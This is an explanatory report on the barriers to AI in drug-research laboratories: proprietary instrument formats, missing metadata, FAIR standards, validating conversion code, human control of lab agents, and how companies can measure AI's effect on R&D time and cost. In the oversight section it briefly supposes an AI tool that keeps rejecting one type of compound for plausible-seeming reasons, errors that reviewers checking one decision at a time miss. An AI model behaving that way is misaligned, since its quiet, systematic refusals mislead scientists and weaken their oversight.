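Suppose a scientist adds a candidate compound to human cells, and a day later an automated cell counter shows that 62% of the cells in a sample are alive. An AI model can learn from that number only if it can read the counter's file, has a record of the conditions and has other results to compare it with.

The counter saves the result in a layout its manufacturer chose. Scripps AI Enablement's *Convert raw analytical instrument data to Allotrope ASM JSON*, a guide for scientists, lists cell counters, plate readers and other instruments that all use different layouts. According to the guide, programs that read these files gradually go out of date as manufacturers release updates. Some files are also in binary formats, which people can't read as text. *Towards Defect Phase Diagrams* (2025), which covers materials research data, describes how researchers must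 decode such files, and must reverse-engineer the format if the manufacturer hasn't published a specification.

Manufacturers have a commercial reason to keep their formats closed. *Open-source models for development of data and metadata standards* gives the example of Bruker's infrared spectrometers, whose files need Bruker's own software. A laboratory with ten years of such files will hesitate to buy another brand.

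The scientist may be able to export the count to a spreadsheet, but according to *Machine Learning for Biomedical Raman Spectroscopy* (2026), converting files can drop details of how the instrument took the measurement or introduce undocumented processing steps. The spreadsheet might include the 62% but not the settings the counter used to tell living cells from dead ones.

The file also does not record the compound, the dose or the type of cell unless someone enters them. Such information about a measurement is called metadata. Without it, 62% could mean that the compound is toxic or that the cells were already unhealthy. A count of untreated cells from the same day would help show which, if someone linked the two counts.

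Published data often lack this context. *How Reusable Are Public Proteomics Datasets in Practice?* examined 500 datasets and found that 34% gave no reliable way to tell which samples belonged to which experimental group. Of the 500, only 27% gave the groups in their metadata, and the remaining datasets required readers to infer them from file or sample names. *The systematic assessment of completeness of public metadata accompanying omics studies* found that studies shared an average of 74.8% of their samples' important characteristics, and only 11.5% of studies shared them all. Drug companies' internal records may be better or worse, but their staff can ask the colleague who ran the experiment if that person still works there.

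The missing details may be in the scientist's ELN, while the sample's history is in the LIMS and the count is on a computer beside the instrument. Attaching the file to the notebook page only partly solves the problem. *A common control and data layer for automated electron microscopy* (2026) argues that a notebook lets people find a measurement but doesn't by itself let them interpret it. A person may understand a note such as "same conditions as Tuesday", but a program probably won't be able to interpret it.

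### How many companies have connected their laboratories?

Benchling, which sells software for storing and connecting laboratory data, has published some of the few figures on what limits AI in the wet lab. DeVos reports in *Benchling report reveals diverging AI strategies between large and small biopharma* that 43% of IT respondents at large companies supported more than 20 scientific applications. At small companies, only 37% of respondents said that more than 60% of their instruments captured data automatically. At large companies, only 41% felt prepared for a connected wet and dry lab, the biggest gap in their readiness for AI.

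According to Benchling's *2024 State of Tech in Biopharma Report* (2024), the survey behind the 41% figure ran from 7 August to 10 September 2024, about 19 months before the London poll. Of the 300 respondents, 42% worked for large companies, so the figure is based on the answers of about 126 people.

For its *2026 Biotech AI Report* (2026), Benchling surveyed about 100 organisations in November 2025, all of them already using AI. Corona reports in *The 2026 AI power shift* that 30% of the heavier users had strong integration between wet and dry labs, compared with 18% of the lighter users. "Strong integration" is probably a stricter standard than feeling prepared, so these figures don't show a decline from 41%. If the two groups were about equal in size, chance could explain the gap between 30% and 18%.

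### What happens to failed experiments?

If the compound has no effect on the cells, the scientist has little reason to write up the result and may move on to the next compound. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that this was sensible when finding a record of a failure took more effort than repeating the experiment. LLMs have made such records much easier to search, but the published results used to train a model still overrepresent successes.

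Chemists' habits also bias the data. *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* explains that chemists tend to choose familiar conditions and reagents because these are more likely to work. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that almost 45,000 of 75,600 records for one type of reaction involved the same reagent. When researchers reproduced that imbalance in a model's training data, the model's prediction error rose by about 30%.

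The best-known evidence for recording failed experiments doesn't isolate the value of the failures. *Scaling Science* (2026) cites an older experiment in which a model trained on records that included failures recommended conditions for making crystals. These worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions that people chose. The experiment compared the model with people rather than with the same model trained only on successes.

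A study described in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* comes closer. Researchers started with a model that correctly predicted the outcome of one family of reactions 52.9% of the time. Training it on 22 successful reactions raised this to 54.9%, which they didn't count as an improvement. Using the same 22 successes with 748 negative examples and a different training method raised it to 58.6%. But with 220 successes, ordinary training on the successes alone did better. Negative examples therefore seem most useful when successes are rare, as they often are early in a drug project. The researchers generated the negative examples by computer, so real failures might help more or less.

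Records of failed experiments can also save bench work without being used to train a model. *Biopharma Leaders Confront Operational Realities and Data Hurdles at BIO 2026 AI* (Chau, 2026) reports a case that Benchling's chief executive, Sajith Wickramasekara, described at a conference. A large drug company had AI agents search 10,000 past experiments before it began 20 mouse studies, and found that it had already done 18 of them. The case may be unusually favourable, since the company is unnamed and Benchling sells software for this kind of record-keeping. Even so, the agents could find the earlier studies only because the company had recorded them.

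AI can use untidy lab records. *Data Management and Analysis of Metal–Organic Framework Synthesis Using Data Models* describes a project notebook with 183 attempts to make a porous material, including many unpublished failures. An LLM extracted the conditions from the text, and the researchers studied which of them produced the material.

Many companies may not even be using the records they have. In the Pistoia Alliance's Boston poll of late 2025, only 36% of respondents said they were feeding internal documents into their models. More than 170 people attended the conference, but the announcement doesn't give the number who voted. The question covered documents but not instrument data, which are harder to connect.

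### What would data standards fix?

The usual goal is FAIR data, meaning data that are findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The table applies each principle to the cell count.

| Principle | What it would mean for the cell count |
|---|---|
| Findable | The result has a permanent identifier and comes up in a search for the compound |
| Accessible | Colleagues and software with permission can retrieve it without asking for the file |
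| Interoperable | The file has a published format and standard terms, so different programs read it the same way |
| Reusable | The record includes the cells, dose, exposure time and untreated control, and the terms for using it |

Data standards already exist for many instruments. The Allotrope Simple Model, for example, has a common format for each laboratory technique and separates raw measurements from values calculated from them. *Embedding FAIR Data Practices in Shared Core Resource Facilities* (Ghosh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists mzML for mass spectrometry and OME-TIFF for microscope images, but reports that adoption is uneven among laboratories and manufacturers.

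A company can adopt a standard without replacing its old systems. *AIMBio-Mat* (2026) recommends adapters, programs that translate each system's records into a shared format, note any change of units and keep a link to the original. It advises companies to only read from the old systems at first and to write to them after testing. *Developing Sustainable Chemistry with AI* argues that several formats can coexist if their designs are public. It also credits good data management in structural biology with making AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, possible.

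When metadata are recorded matters more than which format is used. *Improving the FAIRness and Sustainability of the NHGRI Resources Ecosystem* recommends recording them when an experiment produces the data, because adding them later introduces errors and duplicates work. Pistoia Alliance and Zühlke call this "FAIR by design" and say many companies still clean up their data afterwards instead. In the cell example, the scientist can scan the compound's barcode in a few seconds on the day of the experiment, but a year later nobody may be able to work out which bottle was used.

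FAIR data can be poor training data. Makarov, Sänger and colleagues (2026) say in *Why Do AI Projects Fail in Drug Development and Pharma?* that AI-ready data also need a consistent structure and a description of their limitations. For example, a perfectly labelled count is findable and accessible, but it is hard to learn from if the experiment had no untreated control.

### Why do companies have AI write the conversion code?

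An LLM could read the counter's file and produce a standard version directly. Companies prefer the conversion code that Baber described because they can validate it, which means documenting proof that it works as intended.

Anthropic's *How to use the Instrument Data to Allotrope Skill with Claude* describes a tool for this purpose that identifies the instrument from the file, converts the data to the Allotrope format and can export a program that repeats the conversion. The tool uses an open-source library by Benchling where it can, so even the first conversion doesn't depend entirely on the LLM. A company using the tool can then test the exported program on files whose correct values it knows, including some with missing values or unusual units. If every value matches, the company approves that version and repeats the tests when the program or the instrument's software changes.

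Code can be wrong too, but its mistakes are easier to find than an LLM's. If an LLM converts 99.9% of a company's 10,000 files correctly, ten files will be wrong, and the company won't know which ones. A program that misreads a unit will do so in every file of that kind, so a few good test files should expose the error. The company can then correct one line and convert everything again.

The LLM may also change after the company has tested it. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) warns that the behaviour of a model run by an outside provider can change while the product's name stays the same. Researchers therefore need to record the exact version they used.

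Regulators have proposed requiring consistency from AI used in drug manufacturing. *Annex 22*, a draft from PIC/S, an international group of inspectorates, covers AI that affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The European Commission also put the draft out for consultation. It applies to models that give identical outputs for identical inputs, and it says companies should not use LLMs for such critical work. That restriction doesn't cover code written by an LLM, because the draft applies to models that learn from data, not to explicitly programmed software.

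The rule may become less strict. The annex was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a summer workshop at which the agency asked experts whether safeguards could make LLMs acceptable. The draft doesn't apply to early research, but a research laboratory still needs consistent conversion to compare a compound it tested in March with one it tested in October.

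### What would better data leave unchanged?

Even with perfect records, a person or a machine still has to do the experiment. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from NTI, a US non-profit that works on security risks, calls the gap between AI's computing abilities and physical laboratory work "a significant constraint". *How AI Is and Isn't Rewriting the Life of a Drug*, from the investment bank William Blair, says most of the work needed to get a compound into human trials is making, testing and validating it, so an AI that proposes more good candidates increases the demand for laboratory work.

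Suppose a design-make-test-analyse cycle takes ten weeks, two of them for design and analysis. An AI that did both instantly would shorten the cycle by only 20%, while halving the time for making and testing would shorten it by 40%.

Some of that time depends on biology. Many human cell lines take about a day to divide, and some animal safety studies last six months. Wickramasekara is optimistic about AI but accepts that it can't make cells grow faster, and expects it to reduce the administration and analysis around experiments. AI can also save time by choosing better experiments, so that the laboratory needs fewer rounds, though each round would still take as long.

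Lab skills that aren't written down also limit the use of AI. Experienced scientists may judge by eye whether cells are healthy, or know how hard to tap a dish to loosen the cells. A video system like the Max Planck one can capture only what scientists show or explain. A robot may also need different instructions from a person, which could be one reason Red Queen Bio's robot got far fewer colonies than people did from the same protocol.

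Robots are also expensive. In Benchling's 2024 survey, large companies rated robotics as highly useful, but respondents at companies of all sizes made it a lower investment priority, partly because of the cost. Only 27% of respondents at small companies had adopted robotics and automation, and half of the rest doubted that they needed them.

Such doubts can be reasonable, because experiments in early research change often. Suppose scientists need 24 hours to program and test a robot, which then saves them two hours per run. They break even after 12 runs, and the project may need a different experiment by then. If an AI agent cut the preparation to four hours, they would break even after two runs, so AI could make robots worthwhile for many more experiments. Companies can also send samples to an automated laboratory instead of buying robots.

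### Who decides what happens next?

Baber told Buntz that companies struggle with AI "particularly in the wet labs" because of agency, meaning how much of the decision a person keeps. He said scientists don't want to give it up completely and can't do so in regulatory submissions.

There are practical reasons for this caution. Pistoia Alliance and Zühlke recommend that companies log what AI agents do and keep the ability to undo it. A company can restore a database after a bad change, but it can't recover a patient's tissue sample once a robot has used it up, and the scientist will probably have to explain the loss.

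Keeping scientists in control reduces the time automation can save. If a robot finishes a plate at 8 pm and a scientist must approve the next one, the robot may stand idle until morning. A company could instead set limits in advance, for example by letting the software choose any mixture of approved ingredients up to a certain cost. Ginkgo's laboratory did something similar by using a program to reject designs that the robots couldn't carry out.

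People who approve an AI's decisions one at a time can also miss errors that show up only across many decisions. In the Pharmaceutical Online article, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the risk of manufacturing incidents. Reviewers approved the ratings one by one, and each looked reasonable. Bhandari's team then compared several months of ratings and found that one site had never received a high one. The tool had been trained on a different kind of site and had missed some serious incidents. A laboratory could have the same problem if an AI kept rejecting one type of compound for plausible reasons.

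Companies would find it easier to delegate work to agents if they agreed on how to test them. Half of the Boston respondents ranked the lack of shared verification standards as the top barrier. This problem affects agents in general, but it seems at least as serious where agents control equipment.

### Are the models good enough?

The keynote speakers at the Pistoia Alliance's London conference agreed that AI capability is "no longer the constraint", according to the Alliance's summary. A few weeks later, Baber told Buntz that transformer models, the type of AI behind today's LLMs, have "still got a long way to go". He said they make things up and that fixing this will probably take a new architecture.

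Both could be partly right, because a model can be capable without being reliable. One of the people Pistoia Alliance and Zühlke interviewed said the problem is the last 5% of errors, which force users to recheck everything. An AI that is right 95% of the time can do the task, but it saves little time unless checking is much quicker than doing the work.

Others in the industry agree with the conference summary. Wickramasekara said in June that the best models can do more than they are used for. In Benchling's 2026 report, Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, said that for many workflows the bottleneck is now the software around the models. Both have a commercial interest in these views, since Wickramasekara sells such software and Kauderer-Abrams's company sells models.

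Benchling's survey provides some evidence that data limit the use of AI. Corona reports that 55% of organisations gave poor data as a reason for failed AI pilots, making it the most common reason. Adoption was 73% for predicting protein structures, where public data are plentiful, and 29% for predicting how the body absorbs and breaks down a compound, where data are scarcer. But this difference doesn't show whether the limit is the data or the models' capability. A model trained on scarce data makes worse predictions, so one company may blame the data and another the model.

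Pistoia Alliance and Zühlke also conclude that data matter more than models, but the survey in their white paper didn't test this. Respondents rated 19 areas of AI by how advanced their organisation was in each, how much demand it had for each and how suitable each was for collaboration. The conclusion comes mainly from nine interviews, and some interviewees complained about models too. One said that most general-purpose models don't work for many types of pharmaceutical data, and another said that AI performs poorly on images of cells.

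Projects in which the AI had good data are a fairer test. At Ginkgo, robots recorded the results of every mixture, including the poor ones, and GPT-5 made few serious design mistakes. The models that designed proteins for Anthropic also performed well. Outside checks made the models useful despite their errors. Both results, published in 2026, are evidence against Baber's view that progress needs a new architecture, at least for choosing experiments.

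The video system at the Max Planck Institute is a counterexample to the conference summary's claim. It had the full protocol and a recording of the work, yet most of its warnings were wrong. Missing data can't explain most of those errors, so the models themselves must have been a limit, though they were 2025 models and newer ones may do better. The claim is too broad, but it is more accurate for planning experiments and analysing data than for work that depends on seeing and handling samples.

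### Why do AI projects fail?

In their study for the Alliance, Makarov and colleagues found instead that companies' AI projects succeeded or failed mainly for organisational reasons. They drew on workshops held since 2017, the survey with Zühlke, and an analysis of 67 AI projects.

In the latest rounds, over half of respondents described their organisation's oversight of AI as "ad-hoc" or "inconsistent", and fewer than half had received any AI training. A typical workshop involved 80 or more people.

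The August 2025 Zühlke survey is weaker evidence than its description suggests. Makarov and colleagues describe its 54 respondents as senior leaders, but 38.9% were individual contributors, who don't manage a team. The survey page had 1,724 views, so only about 3% of views led to a completed response. People with a strong interest in AI were probably more likely to finish the survey.

The analysis of projects is the most original part. Companies described each project using 47 properties and judged whether it had delivered the business value they wanted. A tool that worked technically but didn't deliver that value counted as a failure. The researchers left out unfinished projects and used chi-square tests, which check whether two characteristics occur together more often than chance would explain.

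Success correlated with the project's maturity, support from the business and support from developers. The researchers found no significant link between success and data quality problems, how staff prepared the data, the type of training data, the use of standard vocabularies, the size of the customer or whether the system ran in the cloud. They also report that the type of model didn't predict success on its own.

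These statistics can't support firm conclusions. The researchers used the usual 0.05 threshold, at which about one test in 20 gives a false positive when there is no real effect. If they tested nearly all 47 properties and none mattered, about two would still look significant, and they mention no correction for this. The three they found are consistent with each other and with earlier research on engineering projects, so chance is a less likely explanation.

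The negative results are even weaker. Suppose 30 of 60 finished projects had data problems, and those projects each had a 50% chance of success, compared with 70% for the rest. That difference would matter, but a chi-square test on so few projects would detect it only about one time in three.

The three properties may also be partly results of success, because a project that is going well attracts support and has time to mature. Companies chose which projects to submit and judged their own projects. The collection covers everything from research to human resources, and the published analysis has no separate result for the wet lab.

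AstraZeneca, Boehringer Ingelheim and Roche, all Alliance members, paid for the study, and each employs one of the five authors. Makarov receives consulting fees from the Alliance. The main finding, that drug companies' own management is more to blame than their suppliers' technology, is unflattering to the funders, but the recommendation to develop shared standards suits the Alliance. The article has since passed peer review at the *Journal of Computer-Aided Molecular Design*, according to the Pistoia Alliance.

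Makarov and colleagues' findings seem to contradict Benchling's survey on two points. They found no link between data problems and failure, while Benchling's respondents blamed data more than anything else. Makarov and colleagues also found that support from the business mattered, but Chau reports that 45% of the organisations Benchling surveyed said executive backing had played no role in their failed pilots.

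The findings about data may differ because of the questions asked. Benchling asked people what had gone wrong, while Makarov and colleagues compared successful projects with failed ones. If nearly every project has bad data, people will often blame the data when a project fails, but bad data won't distinguish the failures from the successes. The successes would differ in whether the company kept paying people to fix the data, which is a form of business support. In a laboratory, that could mean paying someone to connect the cell counter to the notebook and giving scientists time to record the compounds that had no effect.

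## How can a company tell whether AI cuts the cost or time of drug R&D?

A company can test whether AI speeds up laboratory work by recording how long the work takes now, giving an AI tool to some teams before others, and comparing the two groups. With enough teams, that takes a year or two. A similar test of success in clinical trials would take decades, because no company puts enough drugs into trials to get an answer sooner. Some evidence suggests that AI-enabled drugs do better in early trials, but there is no good evidence that AI has shortened drug R&D as a whole.

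### Why might 69% lack metrics?

Drug projects take too long and fail too often to provide a quick test of any tool. Cuffari (2026) says in *From Virtual Molecules to Clinical Trials* that development takes 10 to 15 years or more and that about 90% of candidates fail in clinical trials. A company that began choosing compounds with AI in 2024 may not see the first of them approved until the late 2030s, long after it has replaced the tool.

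It is also hard to tell from a few failed trials whether AI helped. Suppose a company takes five AI-designed candidates into trials. If each has the usual 10% chance of approval, the chance that all five fail is 59%, and if AI has raised each candidate's chance of approval to 15%, it is still 44%.

Many laboratories have no baseline to compare AI against. A laboratory information management system (LIMS) may record when a sample arrived and when its result came out, but not how many hours staff spent on it or when a chemist first proposed the compound. Once everyone is using AI, the laboratory can no longer measure how long that work took without it.

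A company may also buy robots, switch contractors or move to easier targets in the year it adopts AI, which makes AI's effect hard to isolate. Timelines also vary from year to year across the industry. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) cites IQVIA figures that put the length of clinical development at 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. A company whose timelines followed the industry's could have credited AI with saving almost ten months if it adopted it at the start of 2024, or blamed it for a delay of more than a year if it adopted it at the start of 2025.

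Sometimes nobody is responsible for measuring AI's results. One of the leaders interviewed by Pistoia Alliance and Zühlke said "everyone supports AI, but no one owns the outcome". The interviewees described measurement as a critical bottleneck, but it rarely came up in the survey for the same white paper. The white paper suggests that the problem is more visible to the people who decide what to deploy. The survey also asked mainly about technologies, so respondents had little opportunity to mention measurement.

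Clewley (2026), who has spent two decades building AI for drug discovery, says in *Why 95% Of AI Projects Fail and How to Change the Odds* that projects fail when nobody is responsible for "the estimand, the counterfactual and the error bars". The estimand is the exact quantity the company wants to know, such as the number of days from proposing a compound to having its test result. The counterfactual is what that number would have been without AI, and the error bars show how much the number could have varied by chance.

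### What could a company measure?

The measures that are available soonest say least about the cost or time of a drug. The waiting times in the table are rough.

| Measure | Wait | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logins | Days | Whether staff open the tool | Whether it helps them |
| Hours per task | Weeks | Whether a task takes less work | Whether the project moves faster |
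| Cycle time | Months | Whether results arrive sooner | Whether the compounds are any better |
| Cost per candidate | Years | Whether the company reaches trials more cheaply | Whether the candidates work in patients |
| Success in trials | A decade or more | Whether more candidates become drugs | Which of many changes deserves the credit |

Hours per task can mislead even when the timing is accurate, because people change which tasks they do when they have AI. In early 2026 the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but when METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were 1.4 to 2 times.

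METR suspects that people spend some of the saved time on tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. A chemist who makes ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times as fast at making charts, but the project is no further along if it needed only one.

Cycle time is harder to inflate in this way, as long as the company sets the start and finish carefully. If it starts counting when a robot receives the samples, it leaves out the two weeks they spent waiting for the robot. It should start counting when someone proposes the compound and stop when the team has a result it can use to design the next one.

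The cost per candidate has to include failed projects. Suppose ten projects cost $10 million each and two produce a candidate fit for trials. Each candidate then costs $50 million. If AI cuts the cost of every project by 10% but the tool costs $4 million in total, the cost per candidate falls to $47 million. If AI instead helps a third project succeed at no extra cost, it falls to $33 million. But the company could also reach $33 million by lowering its standards and sending a weak compound into trials, so it also needs to track what happens to the candidates.

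Clinical teams have their own intermediate measures. Becky Upton said that companies look at operational indicators as well as direct savings, and that measurement is still at an early stage (Upton and Proch). She listed measures that speakers had presented at the clinical trials congress in May: faster protocol amendments, faster enrolment and fewer data queries.

Enrolment time is the most useful of these measures because it takes up much of a trial. It was 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, according to Applied Clinical Trials. The other two are harder to interpret. A company that amends protocols quickly may still be worse off than one that wrote a sound protocol to begin with. Data queries, which are questions about missing or odd entries, can fall because the data are cleaner or because the software misses more errors.

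### How much does a partial speed-up save?

Take an illustrative design-make-test-analyse cycle of 40 days: 4 for design, 20 for making the compounds, 12 for testing and 4 for analysis.

| What AI halves | Saved per cycle | New cycle | Saved over ten cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and analysis | 4 days | 36 days | 40 days |
| Making and testing | 16 days | 24 days | 160 days |

If AI makes a fraction f of the work k times as fast, it saves f(1 − 1/k) of the total time, which is never more than f.

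The 40 days in the top row are almost six weeks, or about 1% of a ten-year programme, but they may still be worth a lot of money. A drug's patent expires on a fixed date, so launching sooner usually gives the company more time to sell without competition from cheaper copies. For a drug that sells $1 billion a year, six more weeks of sales are worth about $115 million. At the start of clinical trials, when the chance of approval is around 10%, the expected gain is closer to $12 million.

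The company gets that money only if the drug also launches six weeks earlier. If a candidate is ready early but the trial sites aren't, it will just wait longer. According to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), the gaps between one trial and the next grew by three months in 2025, twice the time saved in this example. A company should therefore check both whether the laboratory finished earlier and whether the next step began earlier.

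### How should a company run the comparison?

A company should start by recording a baseline for several months before anyone gets the tool, including the length of each cycle, the hours staff worked on it, the number of compounds and how many experiments staff had to repeat. It should also write down what result would justify keeping the tool, because it is easy to call almost any result a success afterwards. The Pistoia Alliance and Zühlke suggest shared templates for such criteria and for reporting negative results.

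The company can then introduce the tool to a few teams at a time, in random order. Every team gets it eventually, and the teams still waiting show what would have happened without it. Suppose the early teams' average cycle falls from 40 days to 34, while the waiting teams' average falls from 41 to 39 over the same months. Something else, perhaps a quicker supplier, has probably saved everyone two days, so the tool has saved about four days rather than six. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

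Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used a staggered design to study 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times or not at all. The method assumes that early and late adopters would have changed in similar ways without the tools. Chen and Stratton argue that security checks, legal approval and pilots take longer at some firms than at others for reasons unrelated to the firms' growth. A drug company couldn't make that argument if it gave an AI tool to its keenest chemists first, so it should choose at random who gets the tool first.

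Laboratory teams often share equipment, which can also distort the comparison. If the teams with AI propose twice as many compounds, they may fill the queue for the testing robots and slow down the teams without it. The company would then overestimate the tool's benefit. Reserving robot time for each group would reduce the problem.

The calculation should also include errors and rework. Suppose AI cuts the cycle from 40 days to 36, but the share of cycles a team has to repeat rises from 5% to 15%. The average time to a usable result then goes from 42.1 days (40 ÷ 0.95) to 42.4 days (36 ÷ 0.85), so the project saves no time even though the teams feel faster.

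The last step is to subtract the tool's cost, including the work of connecting it, validating it and checking its output. If a tool saves ten scientists two hours a week each, at $100 an hour over 46 working weeks, the time saved is worth $92,000 a year. If the licences cost $30,000 a year and connecting the tool to the LIMS costs $100,000, the company loses $38,000 in the first year and recovers that loss during the second. The right period for judging the return also depends on the kind of AI. According to a session in the Pistoia Alliance's Life Science AI Exchange, AI agents and traditional machine learning need different benchmarks for ROI.

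### How many results would it need?

Researchers usually plan a study to have 80% power at 5% significance. If the effect is as large as they expect, the study will detect it four times out of five, and if there is no effect, it will report one by mistake one time in 20. To compare two averages, each group needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² ÷ d²

where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary, and d is the difference the study should detect. To compare two success rates, p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

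n = (1.96 + 0.84)²[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The table applies these formulas to illustrative cases, with a standard deviation of 15 days for the cycles.

| Effect to detect | Needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 40-day cycle falls by 4 days | About 220 cycles |
| 40-day cycle falls by 16 days | About 14 cycles |
| Phase I success rises from 50% to 75% | About 55 candidates |
| Success across all clinical trials rises from 10% to 15% | About 680 candidates |

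A team that runs 40-day cycles back to back finishes about nine a year, so 24 teams would need about two years to complete two groups of 220 cycles. A large drug company could do that, but a small one probably couldn't. Cycles from the same team tend to be similar, which raises the number needed, but comparing each team with its own baseline offsets part of that increase.

The company can reduce the number of cycles it needs by asking chemists, before they know whether they will have AI, to predict how long each cycle will take. It can then adjust the comparison for cycles that were likely to be slow with or without AI. If the predictions accounted for half of the variation in cycle time, about 110 cycles per group would be enough.

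A pilot that is too small can be worse than none. With 20 cycles in each group, a pilot would detect a real four-day saving only about 13% of the time. The measured saving would have to be nine days or more, over twice the true figure, to be statistically significant. If companies publicise only the pilots that worked, the published savings will be too large even if the calculations are correct.

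Large savings at the bench are much easier to confirm. If a tool halved the time it takes to make and test molecules, even a small company would see the difference within a few months. If several companies had such a tool, some of them should be able to prove the saving by now.

No single company puts enough drug candidates into trials to measure AI's effect on clinical success. A company that put 20 a year into trials, half of them AI-enabled, would need 68 years to fill two comparison groups of 680 each.

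### Why not just ask the scientists?

People can badly misjudge how much time AI has saved them, even on work they have just finished. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR with 16 software developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for that task.

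Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

The trial is a poor guide to how much AI helps today. It had only 16 participants, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% longer to 39% longer. Most participants used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models that are now several generations old. But the trial is good evidence that impressions of how long work takes can't replace timing it. Software developers also get a clear result within hours, while a chemist judging a 40-day cycle has to remember several weeks of waiting and interruptions.

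METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools from August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The raw results, published in February (METR, 2026), suggest that the ten returning developers were now 18% faster with AI and the 47 new ones 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people from taking part. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and couldn't tell how long each task took.

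A drug company could have the same problem. Its chemists will be more willing to work without AI for a comparison if they don't yet depend on it, so the best time to run the study is before the company introduces the tool.

Even when people won't work without AI, a company can compare a new tool with an old one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make the same piece of software run faster. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A company can use this design to judge whether an upgrade is worth buying, but not to measure how much either model helps compared with working without AI.

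### Does more work mean more finished products?

Even an accurate measurement of one task can overstate the benefit to the company. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Developers who adopted all three generations of AI tools increased their output at every stage of software development, but by much less at the later stages.

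| Stage | Increase |
|---|---|
| Saved changes to code | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Finished releases | 30% |

The researchers also looked at four large app stores. The number of new apps had risen unevenly across them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased.

They attribute this to people still having to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate the "elasticity of substitution" between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, where a value below 1 means that more of one can't easily make up for a lack of the other. In a simplified version of their model, where AI's output and human effort start out equal and count equally, doubling AI's output raises the final product by 21%, and making AI's output unlimited raises it by only 26%.

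This study wasn't randomised, so developers who adopt AI may differ from those who don't in ways that matching misses. But Chen and Stratton found much the same with different data. After firms adopted AI agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code, but the number of completed tasks didn't rise significantly. The results rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent more of the code back for changes.

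In drug research, making and testing compounds probably limit the benefits of faster design, as code review does in software. The software percentages won't carry over, because a laboratory experiment takes longer than a code review and costs more to repeat. But a company that counts proposed molecules will still overestimate the benefit of AI, just as a software firm does if it counts lines of code.

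Some work does seem to have sped up overall. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week study of AI research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with around 80% of the acceleration. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so it has fewer physical steps to wait for than drug research.

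METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also shows that such an estimate is uncertain even when the company cooperates. The result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Outsiders can't easily check it because, according to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Drug companies are at least as secretive about their projects, so they may have to do most of this measurement themselves.

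### Have AI-enabled drugs been faster or more successful?

Companies that design drugs with AI report large savings before the first human trial. Scientific Computing World's *Why the AI drug revolution hasn't delivered* cites two. Insilico Medicine reported that 22 of its programmes averaged 12 to 18 months from discovery to the safety studies that precede a first human trial. Recursion took 18 months with one of its drugs.

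Yicai's *AI到底能不能提高药物研发成功率？* (2026) ("Can AI really raise the success rate of drug R&D?") breaks down Insilico's published figures. The company says AI cuts the time between choosing a target and choosing a candidate from four and a half years to 17 months. That would shorten a twelve-and-a-half-year programme by about a quarter, far more than the 1% in the earlier example.

However, Insilico compares its projects with an industry estimate, not with similar projects of its own that didn't use AI. Its cost comparison is weaker still. It puts the same stages at $674 million by conventional methods and $2.6 million with AI. The conventional figures match a well-known 2010 estimate of the cost per approved drug, which includes failed projects and the cost of tying up money for years, while Insilico's figure looks like direct spending on one project.

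Peter Coveney of University College London is more cautious. He told Scientific Computing World that AI might in some cases cut the total time from ten years to nine. His figure is also a guess, but it allows for clinical trials, which AI-designed drugs must still go through.

IQVIA's data suggest that any benefit so far is in success rates rather than speed. The 75% Phase I success rate that Roland reports for small companies' AI-enabled programmes covers the most recent three years. IQVIA compared these programmes with programmes without AI at companies of the same type and size. The AI-enabled group included only programmes in which IQVIA could verify the use of AI, rather than relying on companies' claims.

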